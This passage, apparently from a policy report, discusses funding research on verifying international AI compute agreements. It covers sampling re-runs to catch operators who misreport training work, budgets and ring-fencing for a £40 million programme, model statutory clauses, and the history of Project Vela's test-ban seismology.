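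Suppose that a fraction f of the segments is false. One randomly chosen segment is honest with probability 1 − f, and n of them are all honest with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of segments are false and the verifier re-runs 300, the chance of missing every false segment is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so the chance of catching the operator is about 95%. This formula doesn't depend on the length of the log. In a log of a million segments, 300 are only 0.03% of the work. If 0.1% are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 re-runs for the same confidence.

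A programme manager can use this to estimate how many re-runs an agreement would need. A site with 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed does about 1.26 × 10^27 operations a year. To hide a run of 10^26 operations, the operator would have to misdescribe about 8% of its work, and 37 random re-runs would catch it with 95% probability. At a site with a million chips, the hidden run would be 0.8% of the work, and the verifier would need about 380 re-runs for the same probability.

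These small numbers depend on assumptions that a cheating operator would try to break:

- **The log covers everything.** If hidden work never appears in the log, every logged segment can be true, f is zero and no number of re-runs will help. The verifier needs power readings, network taps or some other way to show that the log accounts for all the machine's time.
- **The operator cannot predict or avoid the sample.** It must hand over the fingerprints before the verifier chooses. It must also produce every record requested, or it could blame broken hardware whenever a false segment comes up. *Fingerprinting* estimates that a cluster of 200,000 chips has about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day, so there would be plenty of excuses.
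- **The verifier samples from the whole log.** Re-running 300 segments from a single day gives only a 1% chance of detection if all the cheating happened on 1% of days. The segments should also be of similar size, because otherwise a few very large ones could contain most of the hidden work.
- **A re-run always exposes a false segment.** If it does so only half the time, the chance of detection with 300 re-runs falls from 95% to 78%.
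- **Honest segments always pass.** If rounding differences make 1% of honest segments fail, an honest operator also has a 95% chance of at least one failure in 300, and the test cannot tell it from the cheat.

The last two are research problems. Software can already reproduce an AI model's output exactly if the hardware, the program and the grouping of requests are the same, but matching results across different chips is harder. Baker and colleagues also want tests to detect code and data designed to pass a partial re-run while misrepresenting the real work. The verifier needs a computer that both sides trust with the developer's secrets, and no such facility exists between rival states.

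Some engineers are already trying to combine these parts. Amodo is building a pilot with network taps and re-running on a rack of H200s, and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out a complete design that doesn't need a chip both sides trust. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that a consensus on what to build was emerging at a workshop of about 40 people. Many of the participants would presumably be candidates for the funding, so a programme manager should also ask people outside the group.

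### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof could in principle show that a calculation followed agreed rules without revealing the model or the data. The verifier would check a short proof instead of repeating the calculation. However, producing such a proof usually takes far more computing than the calculation itself, which is a severe problem for a training run of 10^26 operations.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* notes other weaknesses. Proofs of training need the operator's cooperation. Existing proofs of inference can be fooled by a "hollow" model that takes little compute to run. Another type shows only that at least a certain amount of declared work took place, which does not rule out extra work. Even a perfect proof about one run does not show what the other chips were doing. The missing research includes proofs that need much less compute and a way to tie each proof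 to the physical machine that did the work. A small programme should probably support one or two specialists to follow the field, and expand that support if the compute needed for proofs falls sharply.

### What the hardware costs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, which is roughly $31,000 a chip, or $250,000 for a server with eight. Newer chips cost more. A rack-scale system, which connects dozens of chips so closely that they work almost as one machine, costs upwards of $3 million at the prices assumed here. A prototyping cluster of 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million (£23 million at $1.34 to the pound), excluding the building and the power supply.

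Many good experiments need only a fraction of this. *Fingerprinting* suggests that a basic demonstration of its network device could use one server to run a model and another to check it. The servers would cost about £370,000. Four engineers for six months, at £200,000 a year each with overheads, would cost £400,000. The device's parts should cost less than the engineers' time, so £1 million would be a reasonable budget for a first version.

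Buying hardware has a big advantage over renting it because researchers can open the case, replace the firmware and risk destroying a chip. Cloud providers do not normally allow this, and even a specialist host would set terms of access.

### A £40 million programme

The following four-year budget is illustrative, and no government has proposed it. The second column shows every item halved, and the third shows the same reduced total spent on fewer problems.

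| Item | Full programme | Everything halved | Half the money, fewer problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, at £200,000 a year | £16 million (20 people) | £8 million (10 people) | £9.6 million (12 people) |
| Testbed | £10 million | £5 million | £4 million |
| Red team | £5 million | £2.5 million | £4 million |
| Joint experiments with other states | £5 million | £2.5 million | None |
| Administration and reserve | £4 million | £2 million | £2.4 million |
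| Total | £40 million | £20 million | £20 million |

Twenty researchers would more than double the number of full-time engineers Milton counted, so the programme would have to recruit from neighbouring subjects. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a one-day event in May on subjects ranging from confidential computing to analogue sensors. Hiring should still build up gradually. A team of ten in the first year, twenty in the second and twenty-five in each of the last two would give the same 80 person-years as a constant team of twenty. Pay rises of 3% a year would add roughly £700,000 to the cost of the constant team and a little more to the cost of the growing one, and the reserve would have to cover the increase.

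At first, six of the twenty researchers could work on re-running, five on network devices, four on power measurement, two on attacking chip security, two on finding undeclared sites and one on cryptographic proofs. This split favours re-running and network devices because each makes up for a weakness in the other, and a team can test both without a chip maker's help. Others could reasonably choose a different split, especially if they think secret data centres are the main danger. The manager should expect to change the split after about 18 months. For example, if a red team can still blind the power monitor through its reference recordings, the four researchers working on power measurement could move to exact re-running.

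The testbed's £10 million is about $13.4 million. Two rack-scale systems at $3 million each and ten eight-chip servers at $250,000 each would cost $8.5 million, leaving $4.9 million, or about £3.7 million. Electricity for a constant load of 250 kilowatts, at an assumed £200 per megawatt-hour, would cost about £440,000 a year, or £1.75 million over the programme. That leaves less than £2 million for networking, instruments, cooling and replacing equipment the red team breaks, and any increase in rack prices would reduce that sum.

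The red team's £5 million would pay for five people for four years, with £1 million for equipment and specialist laboratory work. The team should start in the first year. If it starts only when a device is finished, the designers will have spent most of the money before anyone finds its flaws.

Halving every budget item would damage some parts of the programme more than others. The red team would shrink to about two people, who would be very unlikely to know chip security, networks and power electronics well enough to attack all three. The testbed would have only one rack and a few servers, so an experiment that damaged the rack might stop everyone's work.

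It would be better to drop some problems. In the third column, a red team of four remains and twelve researchers work on re-running, network devices and power measurement. The testbed would have about twelve ordinary servers and no rack-scale system, so the results might not carry over to the hardware that large developers increasingly use. The programme would do no research on chip security, undeclared sites or cryptographic proofs. The biggest loss would probably be the joint experiments, because without them the programme would not find out whether engineers from a rival state would accept a device that worked perfectly in one country's laboratory.

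### Choosing between grants, contracts, prizes and a dedicated organisation

A grant funds a research question without specifying the answer, so it suits work whose outcome is uncertain but worth publishing either way, such as repeating the power experiments on other chips or finding the smallest data centre a satellite can detect. Grants are less suitable for integrating a network device, a cluster for re-running computations and their software, because academics get little credit for the months of debugging this takes.

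A contract makes sense once the manager can write down what the programme needs and how to test it. Twelve network taps built to a finished design would suit a contract, as would 200 days of attacks by a security firm. A contract for "a reliable detector of hidden training" would be a mistake at this stage, because the supplier would negotiate an easy definition of "reliable" and deliver a device that met it.

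Prizes need a clear test and plenty of possible entrants. Power analysis is a promising subject because Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson have published their recordings, so people can take part without owning an expensive chip. The organisers would need to make new recordings and keep them secret until the judging, since entrants could tune their detectors to the public ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that NIST, the US standards agency, could run a contest for red teams. Entrants who found a serious weakness should report it privately, so that engineers could try to fix it before publication. Prizes work badly for expensive hardware because most teams cannot afford to build a device in the hope of being paid later.

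A focused research organisation is an independent team set up for a fixed period to solve one engineering problem. It is useful when the problem is too large for a university group and has no customers yet to attract a company. Building a combined system of taps and re-running is such a problem. The organisation may become attached to its first design, so its funding should depend on that design withstanding an attack by outsiders about halfway through.

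The £40 million programme could use all four. Ten researchers in a focused research organisation would cost £8 million over the four years, and grants could pay for the other ten. Contracts would cover the testbed equipment and £4 million of the red team's work. The red team's remaining £1 million could go to a contest instead of specialist laboratory work, with £500,000 for prizes and £500,000 for judges, new recordings and time on the testbed.

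## Protecting the money in law and in the accounts

The £40 million programme would run for four years, so its funding would have to survive several budget rounds and probably one or two emergencies. The usual argument for giving research its own budget is that operational work has deadlines and research doesn't. Managers with one budget for both pay for whatever is due first and cut research when money runs short, even if they think it matters.

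### Testing the argument

Operational work has deadlines. When a company sets a model's release date, government testers have until then to finish. Funding can increase very quickly under this kind of pressure, as it did when AISI received an extra £120 million after the website shutdowns in October.

Research has deadlines too. A contract can require a prototype by a certain month, and a lease on chips runs out. But missing a research deadline has different consequences from missing a deadline for testing a model. If a model test is late, a risky model may be released unchecked, and a minister has to explain why. If a power monitor is six months late, hardly anyone outside the laboratory will mind, because no treaty depends on it yet. The argument for ring-fencing is just as strong when it rests on this difference.

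Some historical evidence suggests that shared budgets favour urgent work. In 1991 the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on science and technology, concluded that research on verifying arms control focused too much on short-term needs and isolated problems, and too little on long-term goals. That finding concerns what the researchers worked on, and doesn't prove that operational programmes took their money.

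Embassy security is a clearer case, described in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Foreign Relations Authorization Act, Fiscal Years 2000–2001* (1999). A 1985 review found serious weaknesses at US embassies, and the next year Congress authorised $2.1 billion for a construction programme. Congress never appropriated the full amount, and the State Department didn't commit all the money it received. When the Soviet Union broke up, the department had to open several new posts while the budget deficit was growing, and by the early 1990s the programme was "all but forgotten". In 1998, bombs at the embassies in Kenya and Tanzania killed more than 200 people.

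Preventive work with no deadline had lost out to urgent work. But ring-fencing the money would not have rescued the whole programme. The department had completed only 7 of its 57 planned projects by September 1991, which congressional auditors blamed partly on the lack of a firm strategy.

The conclusion that managers cut research before anything else is the weakest step in the argument, because the committee also mentions two pieces of operational equipment that nearly lost their funding: the WC-135 aircraft, which collects debris from nuclear tests, and the Cobra Dane radar, which monitors missile tests in the northern Pacific. Both helped the officials who judged whether other states were keeping their commitments. But those officials didn't control the budgets, and the defence and intelligence agencies that did had other priorities.

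Verification loses funding when the people who control the budget are not the people who need the result. An AI institute that ministers judge by its model tests would get little credit for developing a monitor that the foreign ministry might need in 2030. The argument for keeping the money separate applies especially to research, because the officials who will use it may not have been appointed yet.

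### The case against a separate budget

A separate budget is rigid. The US administration made the case for flexibility when it requested $5 billion for an America First Opportunity Fund in fiscal 2027. According to Roll Call, the State Department said the fund would preserve its ability to "surge resources", while critics had accused the administration of setting up a foreign policy slush fund. The fund's flexibility could make both descriptions accurate.

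The objection is weaker for verification research because the sums are small. The programme's £10 million a year is only about an eighth of AISI's estimated yearly budget from the 2025 settlement. Taking all of it would help only slightly in an emergency and would stop the research. However, the engineers are harder to replace than the money, and the government might have good reason to borrow some of them in a real crisis. The rules should therefore allow engineers to be lent on strict terms.

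Duplication is a more serious problem. Congress made the Bureau of Verification and Compliance a separate bureau within the State Department. Soon afterwards, the department's Office of Inspector General's *Bureau of Verification and Compliance* (2004) found that the bureau had developed the independent voice Congress wanted. The report also found turf battles and overlapping responsibilities among three arms-control bureaus, where some staff were overworked and others had too little to do. The verification bureau was building an intelligence capability that another bureau might have handled better. The inspectors wanted to make the verification bureau a smaller specialised unit reporting directly to the Secretary of State.

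Most of these troubles came from giving verification a bureau with a say in policy, which a research fund doesn't need. A fund can employ a few administrators and buy everything else, although even a small one needs accountants and contract lawyers, whom a large institute already employs.

Separation could also leave researchers out of touch with the people who will use their equipment. To help prevent this, users could publish a list of what they need without controlling the money. The State Department's *Verification Technology Research and Development Needs* (2013) is such a list. Its introduction says that some needs might be met by using existing technology in unconventional ways, while others would take years of basic research and then a properly funded process for turning the results into working systems. But users tend to ask for improved versions of what they already have, so the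 fund should also be free to support work that nobody has requested.

A separate budget is also easier to abolish, because everyone can see it. Five million pounds inside a large institute may survive for years under a sympathetic director, while a budget line called "AI compute verification research" has few natural defenders in a bad budget year. There is no complete answer to this, but ministers would have to end the programme openly, so its supporters would know about the decision and could argue against it.

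### Five ways to hold the money

The US and British systems offer several ways to keep a research budget separate, and an international body offers another. These methods differ mainly in who must agree before the money can be spent on something else.

| Instrument | Who can move the money | Procedure | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in a US appropriation | The department, within limits set by Congress | Notice to the appropriations committees | Committee staff, and the public if the notice is published |
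| Fund created by statute | The legislature, if the law bans other uses | A new law, or no further payments | Legislators and anyone who follows the budget |
| Multi-year money | Whoever could move a single year's money | The same procedure, or a law cancelling the balance | Finance officials watching for unspent money |
| Ring-fenced UK settlement | The Treasury, usually at a department's request | Treasury approval | Treasury and department officials, but often nobody outside |
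| Trust fund at an international body | The donors and the host body together | A change to their agreement | All the donors |

**A line in an appropriation** is quick to create, but its protection depends on how finely the budget documents divide the money. For fiscal 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee published a statement requiring agencies to notify the committees of any reprogramming (moving money between purposes within an account). The rule applies at the most detailed level of the budget documents, so moving money out of verification research requires a notice if the documents list that research separately, but probably not if they list only "AI safety".

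Even a notice may be hard to read. The State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) covers a spending plan for a whole group of diplomatic accounts, and the plan serves as the notification. This plan replaced an earlier one, so a reader looking for a small change might have to compare the two. The funding line also has to be kept in each year's appropriations bill. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations* notes that Congress may create or eliminate accounts.

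**A statutory fund** is harder to redirect because ministers can't change its purpose by themselves, but they may still be able to leave it empty. In the United States, Congress normally authorises spending in one law and provides the money in another, so a fund can exist for years with nothing in it. A duty to spend is not much better if the law doesn't specify an amount. The U.S. Code's *Arms control verification* requires an agency to "allocate sufficient resources" to a database of verification research, but a manager could call almost any amount sufficient.

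**Multi-year money** mainly protects a programme against the effects of delays. The two racks and ten servers in the illustrative testbed would cost about £6.3 million. If the supplier promised them for the eleventh month of the first year but delivered them two months late, they would arrive in the second year. British budgeting generally counts equipment against the year in which it arrives, so the programme would have about £6.3 million left over in the first year and a bill for the same amount in the second. Without permission to carry the money forward, it could be unable to pay for the testbed. The risk is smaller under US rules, because signing the contract is generally enough to commit the money.

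Permission to keep money for several years doesn't stop a government from cancelling it, and large unspent balances are an obvious place to look for savings. In its 2027 budget for the State Department and other international programmes, the White House proposed $2.3 billion of rescissions, which take back money that Congress has already granted. Including these rescissions, the request was 29.1% below the 2026 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs*.

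**A ring-fenced settlement** is the simplest option in Britain. When the Treasury sets a department's budget, it can reserve some of the money for a specific purpose, and the department then needs Treasury permission to spend it on anything else. This protects the money well from an institute's director, but hardly at all from the Treasury. Parliament votes on much larger totals, and the Treasury doesn't normally publish its settlement letters, so outsiders may never learn that the ring fence existed or was removed. The government could fix this by publishing the terms and announcing every change.

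**A trust fund** at an international body makes it difficult for any one government to redirect the work. Donors agree on a purpose, and the host body spends the money and reports to them. But each donor can usually stop paying, the host normally charges for administration, and agreeing on the rules takes time. A trust fund would suit joint experiments with rival states better than it would suit the first prototypes.

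The strongest arrangement for a national programme would be a statutory fund with a multi-year budget and its own line in the published accounts. Legislation is slow, so a British government could start with a published ring-fenced settlement and pass the law during the first year or two.

### The Key Verification Assets Fund

The nearest precedent for such a fund is a much smaller American one. In April 1999 the US government abolished the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, founded in 1961, and moved its work into the State Department. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee worried that verification would lose its influence there, since enforcing an agreement can damage relations with the country that has broken it. The committee's bill therefore created an assistant secretary for verification and a protected fund.

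Later that year the U.S. Congress put the Key Verification Assets Fund into law and authorised $5 million for it in each of the fiscal years 2000 and 2001. The Secretary of State may transfer the money to the Defense Department, the Energy Department or any part of the intelligence community for "retaining, researching, developing, or acquiring technologies or programs" to verify arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament commitments. Under the heading "Prohibition on reprogramming", the law forbids any other use of the money, "notwithstanding any other provision of law".

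This was less than a tenth of 1% of the $6.4 billion that the committee's bill authorised for fiscal 2000, and it came out of the State Department's existing money. The committee expected the department to use it as "seed money", for example by running a competition among other agencies' laboratories, or to keep important equipment going until there was a better source of funds. It didn't want the Fund to pay for equipment in the long term. The committee mentioned the WC-135 and Cobra Dane to explain why the Secretary needed discretionary money, but this doesn't show that the Fund later paid for either.

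The Fund's ban on other uses is clear, and it separates verification from the rest of the department's work. But the section protects research much less well, because the permitted purposes include keeping and buying operational equipment. A Secretary could spend the whole $5 million on a few months of a radar's running costs, cancel every research project, and still comply with the law.

The wording on the amount is also weak. The law makes $5 million "authorized to be available", which permits the department to use that much but does not require it to. The ban applies only to money that the department has made available to the Fund. The committee used firmer wording elsewhere in the same bill, where it required at least $8 million for the office that licenses arms exports.

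The section also doesn't require a public report on the Fund. Another part of the U.S. Code requires reports to Congress on how much of the State Department's research money is spent on verification issues and how many full-time professionals each agency assigns to verification. The reports must also cover any significant loss of the country's ability to verify agreements in force. This information is useful, but a total for the department doesn't show what a single fund paid for.

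The Fund did last. The State Department put the assistant secretary in charge of it when the new bureau became fully operational on 1 February 2000. In 2004 the department still described the Fund as a way to preserve verification equipment and start the development of new technology. At a review of the Fund's programme in March 2017, Ford (2017), then a White House official, said that it had been improving technical capabilities for almost two decades and praised its partnerships with private companies. But he had once worked in the bureau and was speaking to its staff, and he didn't name any technology that the Fund had produced.

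The law still banned other uses of the money, in the original wording, after amendments up to December 2022. The Fund therefore kept its name and legal protection through a reorganisation and several administrations. It has not been established how much the Fund received each year after 2001 or what the money bought. Without those accounts, nobody can say whether the money stayed separate in practice.

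In 2004 the inspectors found that the bureau managing the Fund needed better financial controls, though they didn't mention any misuse of the Fund in their summary. The State Department Office of Inspector General's later *Inspection of the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance* recommended a planning unit to set the successor bureau's priorities. A ban on other uses can keep money inside a programme, but managers still have to choose good projects.

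### How the money leaks away

The most visible way for a government to divert the money is to reprogram it. It can also divert money through savings during the year, overhead charges, loans of staff or a broader definition of the programme's purpose, and these changes may not show in the original budget line.

A finance ministry that needs savings during the year will look for programmes with unspent money, which research programmes often have because they spend late. OpenOMB's *Working Capital Fund*, a record of how the White House budget office released money from one account, includes a footnote that limits the account's uncommitted balances to three uses: closing things down, absorbing the US aid agency's functions into the State Department, and making payments required by law. The budget office could impose this restriction through its ordinary control of spending, without a new act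 of Congress. A research fund with a large balance could face a similar restriction.

Some balances need regular review, though. The State Department Office of Inspector General told the managers of the department's separate Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund to check regularly whether embassies and other offices still needed the money set aside for them. The managers could then use any surplus for the fund's other projects. This is much better than returning the money to the Treasury, but somebody has to keep track of old contracts.

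Overhead charges are harder to judge because the programme needs offices, computers and payroll staff, but a protected budget can end up funding services that other teams use. When inspectors visited the verification bureau in 2004, one of its offices was providing computer support for four bureaus, and the inspectors recommended moving it elsewhere. Unless the other three bureaus paid their share, part of the verification budget was supporting them. If a host took 10% of the programme's £40 million for overheads, it would use up the entire £4 million allowance for administration and reserve.

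Lending staff to other teams adds no cost in the accounts. The verification bureau's leaders assigned people to teams outside their formal offices, which the inspectors thought gave useful flexibility but undermined supervisors. It isn't known whether research suffered, and salary records alone would not show it.

A broader purpose can achieve the same result permanently. In the early 2000s, the description of the Defense Department's Arms Control Technology project covered developing new technology, giving negotiators technical advice, supporting judgements about compliance, and helping with peacekeeping. In consecutive columns of its budget table, the project falls from 62.1 to 36.5, apparently in millions of dollars, a drop of 41%. A manager could have protected any one of these activities at the expense of the others while staying within the project's stated purpose, and readers couldn't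 tell from the total alone which activity had lost money.

### What would be left of £40 million

Suppose that the programme receives £10 million in cash each year and prices rise by 3% a year. In first-year prices, the four payments are worth

10 + 9.71 + 9.43 + 9.15 = £38.29 million.

Next, the finance ministry takes back 5% of each payment, which leaves £36.37 million. The programme keeps paying all twenty researchers and cuts other spending. Finally, the host institute lends four of the twenty to operational work for the full four years without reimbursing the programme. At £200,000 a year each, in first-year prices, this costs the programme another £3.2 million.

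| Step | Loss (£ million) | Left for research (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Original budget | – | 40.00 |
| 3% inflation on flat cash | 1.71 | 38.29 |
| 5% clawback | 1.91 | 36.37 |
| Four researchers lent to operations | 3.20 | 33.17 |

The programme would lose £6.83 million, or 17%, without anyone having decided to cut it by nearly that much. If officials had costed it a year before it started, the extra year of inflation would take about £1.1 million more.

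The staff loans are the largest loss and the hardest to see. An auditor who checked only cash would find that the programme had received £38 million of its £40 million and spent it all on its own staff and equipment, but research would have lost 16 of its 80 person-years. If the borrowed engineers were the four working on power measurement, that line of research would end.

Inflation and the clawback together cut £3.63 million from the budget for everything except the researchers. That is nearly as much as the £4 million set aside for administration and reserve. If the programme protected its administration, it could instead lose most of the £5 million for its red team. A manager might well choose this, because a device looks more successful when nobody is attacking it.

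Preventing these losses would be fairly cheap. Raising the payments in line with 3% inflation would cost an extra £1.84 million in cash over the four years. Banning the clawback would cost the finance ministry £2 million that it had already promised to spend. The operational programme would have to pay for the engineers it borrowed, which is reasonable because it had been using their work without paying for it.

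### Model clauses

These clauses are written for a British statute, and the figures in them are illustrative. Rules protecting the researchers' scientific judgement would go in a separate part of the law.

1. **Purpose.** The Fund pays for inventing, building and attacking methods of verifying rules on AI compute. It may not pay for testing AI models, enforcing export controls, collecting intelligence or running verification equipment that is already in service.

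2. **Payments.** The Treasury must pay the Fund £10 million in its first year. In each of the next three years, it must pay the same amount plus inflation since the first year.

3. **Unspent money.** The Fund keeps any money left at the end of a year. It must check every six months whether its contractors still need the money set aside for them. Two years after the last payment, it returns whatever it has not committed.

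4. **Separate account.** The Fund has its own bank account and its own line in the published accounts. No department may include it in a general savings target.

5. **No other use.** Nobody may use the Fund's money for another purpose, whatever any earlier law allows. The only exception is an emergency loan.

6. **Emergency loans.** A minister may borrow up to £1 million from the Fund in any year. Within five working days, the minister must tell Parliament the amount, the reason and the repayment date. The department must repay the loan within twelve months.

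7. **Staff.** Researchers record how they divide their time between the Fund and other work. An operational programme may borrow a researcher for up to three months if it pays the full cost in advance. It may not have more than two at once.

8. **Overheads.** A host organisation may charge only for services that the Fund uses, up to 8% of the Fund's yearly spending. It must publish an itemised bill.

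9. **Reporting.** Each year the Fund publishes what it received, spent, lent and returned. It also publishes the number of person-years spent on each research problem and lists any work it has stopped for lack of money or staff. The National Audit Office checks the time records as well as the accounts.

10. **Users.** Government bodies that may one day carry out verification publish a yearly list of what they need. The Fund must reply in public, but it decides what to support and must spend at least a quarter of its research money on problems that are not on the list.

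## Deciding who runs the programme

The body that holds the ring-fenced money has to choose projects, sign contracts and stop failing work. Almost any public body could do this for the illustrative £40 million programme, but the choice of body affects whom the programme can hire, what it can publish and how easily another team can borrow its engineers.

A good host would understand both AI hardware and how people cheat on agreements. It would have to handle some secrets, because the people best able to break a monitor may work for an intelligence agency. It would also have to publish enough for a rival state to trust the equipment. It should be able to start quickly and have no urgent operational work of its own. The table rates six kinds of host on these points.

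| Host | Expertise | Secrecy | Speed | Distance from operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence research agency, such as DARPA | Good at building prototypes through contractors | Can bring in classified attackers, but rival states will suspect its equipment | Fast | Few daily operations, but close to military interests |
| National laboratory | Strong on sensors, seals and tampering, weaker on AI workloads | Used to secrets, but hard for foreign researchers to enter | Moderate | Fair, though weapons work may come first |
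| AI institute that tests models | Strong on AI models, weaker on hardware | Holds company secrets and depends on companies' trust | Fast | Poor |
| Civil science council, such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) | Reaches many universities, but rarely builds complete systems | Open, so classified attacks are hard to arrange | Slow | Very good |
| Arms-control agency | Knows what negotiators need, but has few engineers | Used to secrets | Slow | Fair, though close to the negotiations |
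| Consortium with industry | Knows the newest hardware best | Members may restrict what it publishes | Depends on how soon members agree | Far from government operations, close to the companies it would help to check |

No host is strong in every column, but these ratings are rough judgements, and a good director could make up for a host's weakness. The United States faced a similar choice in 1959, when it needed research on how to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and it picked a defence agency.

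### Why ARPA got Project Vela

*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how far the diplomats had got ahead of the science in 1958. That summer, American, British and Soviet experts met in Geneva and agreed on a plan for a worldwide monitoring network of 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships, although they had data from only one underground nuclear explosion. Sir William Penney, who led the British delegation and proposed the network, believed it would identify 90% of earthquakes equivalent to explosions of 5 kilotons or more.

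Within months, new American tests suggested that the threshold would be nearer 20 kilotons. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation then argued that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300.

In March 1959 a panel chaired by Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on better instruments and basic seismology, about 26 times the $0.7 million or so a year that pure seismology in the United States had been getting. It also recommended $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. The Defense Department started the programme on 2 September 1959 and gave the money to its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997).

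ARPA was probably chosen largely because it was available. The government had set it up a year and a half earlier, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and it was losing most of its space projects to NASA and the armed services. It worked mainly through contractors and other agencies, so it didn't need to build a laboratory first. The Air Force already had experience detecting foreign tests, and ARPA's first order, a few weeks later, paid the Air Force for research. The United States had no arms-control agency until 1961.

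The programme, Project Vela, had three parts, according to Defense Media Network. Vela Hotel put detectors on satellites, Vela Sierra used ground-based instruments to detect above-ground explosions, and Vela Uniform used seismology to detect underground tests. Los Alamos, a national laboratory that designed nuclear weapons, made the satellites' sensors. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey planned and built a network of seismographs. Robert Sproull, ARPA's director from 1963 to 1965, said in an interview that one of the agency's great strengths was bringing together teams that don't ordinarily work together (DARPA, *Dr. Robert Sproull*, 2006).

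### What Vela cost and what seismologists gained

A research agency can lose interest in a subject even when it has no inspections to carry out. The United States spent $202 million on the seismology before 1970, not counting the satellites, according to the National Research Council. Much of this paid for installing and running large groups of seismometers. ARPA's yearly seismic research budget then fell from $31 million in 1970 to $9 million in 1975 and $8 million in 1979, before recovering to $18 million in 1982. These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, so the real fall was steeper.

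Universities received around $6 million a year from ARPA until 1983. Before Vela, only a few tens of institutions in the world practised seismology. Their records were mostly on paper, and people outside the owning institution rarely saw them.

The Coast and Geodetic Survey's World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network changed this. It grew to about 125 stations, most outside the United States, and each recorded continuously in the same format. Seismologists could now compare recordings of the same earthquake from many countries. According to Richards and Zavales, the network also provided important support for the theory of plate tectonics in the 1960s.

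Scientists with no particular interest in test bans therefore had a reason to value the network. AI verification has nothing like it yet. A set of power recordings from many kinds of chip, made with identical instruments and open to any university, might similarly attract computer engineers, who could also use it to study energy efficiency.

### What Vela had settled by 1963

Six of the new stations picked up the first Soviet underground nuclear test in October 1961, and several detected a French test in Algeria the following May.

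Better data also showed American experts that the Soviet Union had far fewer earthquakes that a monitor might mistake for explosions than they had thought. They were most concerned about shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75, which they then equated with a test of 19 or 20 kilotons. They lowered their estimate of these from 100 a year to about 40, and by August 1962 they expected only 10 to 15 events of this size to remain unidentified. The United States had been asking for as many as twenty on-site inspections a year on Soviet territory. It later reduced this to eight to ten, while the Soviet Union would accept two or three. Vela's results probably contributed to the American concession, though the Cuban missile crisis had also made both governments more willing to compromise.

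Other results were discouraging. In December 1961, a 3-kiloton explosion in salt in New Mexico produced larger signals than an earlier 5-kiloton explosion in volcanic rock in Nevada, so it was hard to judge the size of a test without knowing the local geology. Seismologists also calculated that the New Mexico explosion was about 130 kilometres deep, when it was actually about 350 metres deep. They would have classed an event at 130 kilometres as an earthquake. A test in loose sediment produced only a seventh of the signal it would have produced in the Nevada rock.

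Vela didn't settle the question of cavities either. In March 1963 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of 200. The programme had planned six explosions to test this but suspended the work for lack of money. When work resumed, the planners expected to spend $3.2 million on a cavity for a 100-ton explosion. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started building it. Richards and Zavales take this as a sign that a state would find such a test difficult to carry out, even without trying to keep it secret.

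The treaty signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Its text included no verification system, and each side would use whatever monitoring it could do from outside the other's territory.

Two accounts of the first Vela launch differ on the date, but both put it after the governments signed the treaty. DARPA's *Vela*, a short official history, dates the launch of the first two satellites to three days after the signing, while Sproull, who took over in September, remembered it happening under him. Officials may have had confidence in the design when they signed, but they had no measurements from it. Tony Tether, a later DARPA director quoted by Defense Media Network, was therefore probably overstating the case when he said that the United States joined the treaty only because of Vela Hotel.

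Faster research might not have produced a complete ban. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the network planned in Geneva. But a complete ban might have failed in the Senate even if the two sides had agreed on a number of inspections. Sproull later said in the DARPA interview that he thought neither government had wanted an underground ban and that the argument about inspections had been irrelevant. If he was right, better seismology would have removed the official objection without changing the outcome.

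### The case against a Pentagon agency

The Defense Department wanted nuclear tests to develop weapons, and one of its agencies, ARPA, was managing the research on whether a test ban could be verified. Critics questioned whether ARPA should have had the job. A department that disliked the treaty could have underfunded the research or withheld encouraging results.

The critics had some evidence. In May 1960, a study sponsored by the department estimated that installing 21 monitoring posts in the Soviet Union would cost between $1 billion and $5 billion. The plan included large airfields and hired icebreakers. According to Richards and Zavales, officials declared the study invalid a few weeks later because the estimate was inflated. The department also planned to use Vela's nuclear explosions, which were supposedly for seismology, to study the effects of weapons.

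By the early 1970s, senior Pentagon research officials saw the remaining Vela work as a burden ARPA carried to keep supporters of a test ban happy. They planned to finish most of it by 1974, but a public controversy over what ARPA had achieved and how frankly it had disclosed its results made that politically impossible.

Some evidence also favours ARPA. Its research reduced the estimated number of suspicious earthquakes, which helped the case for a ban. Sproull recalled that the Air Force always wanted more tests, while ARPA and its contractors wanted fewer.

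ARPA's position inside the Pentagon may have helped the 1963 treaty. President Kennedy thought he needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to get it through the Senate. Sproull's first task was to help the Chiefs prepare their testimony, and they wanted assurance that the United States could detect violations. They might have been harder to convince if the same data had come from a civilian institute. One of their conditions for supporting the treaty was that the country improve its ability to monitor it, which gave Vela a reason to continue.

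Giving the work to a different American agency wouldn't have won Soviet trust. *Science and politics in early nuclear test ban negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes how US and Soviet scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and data.

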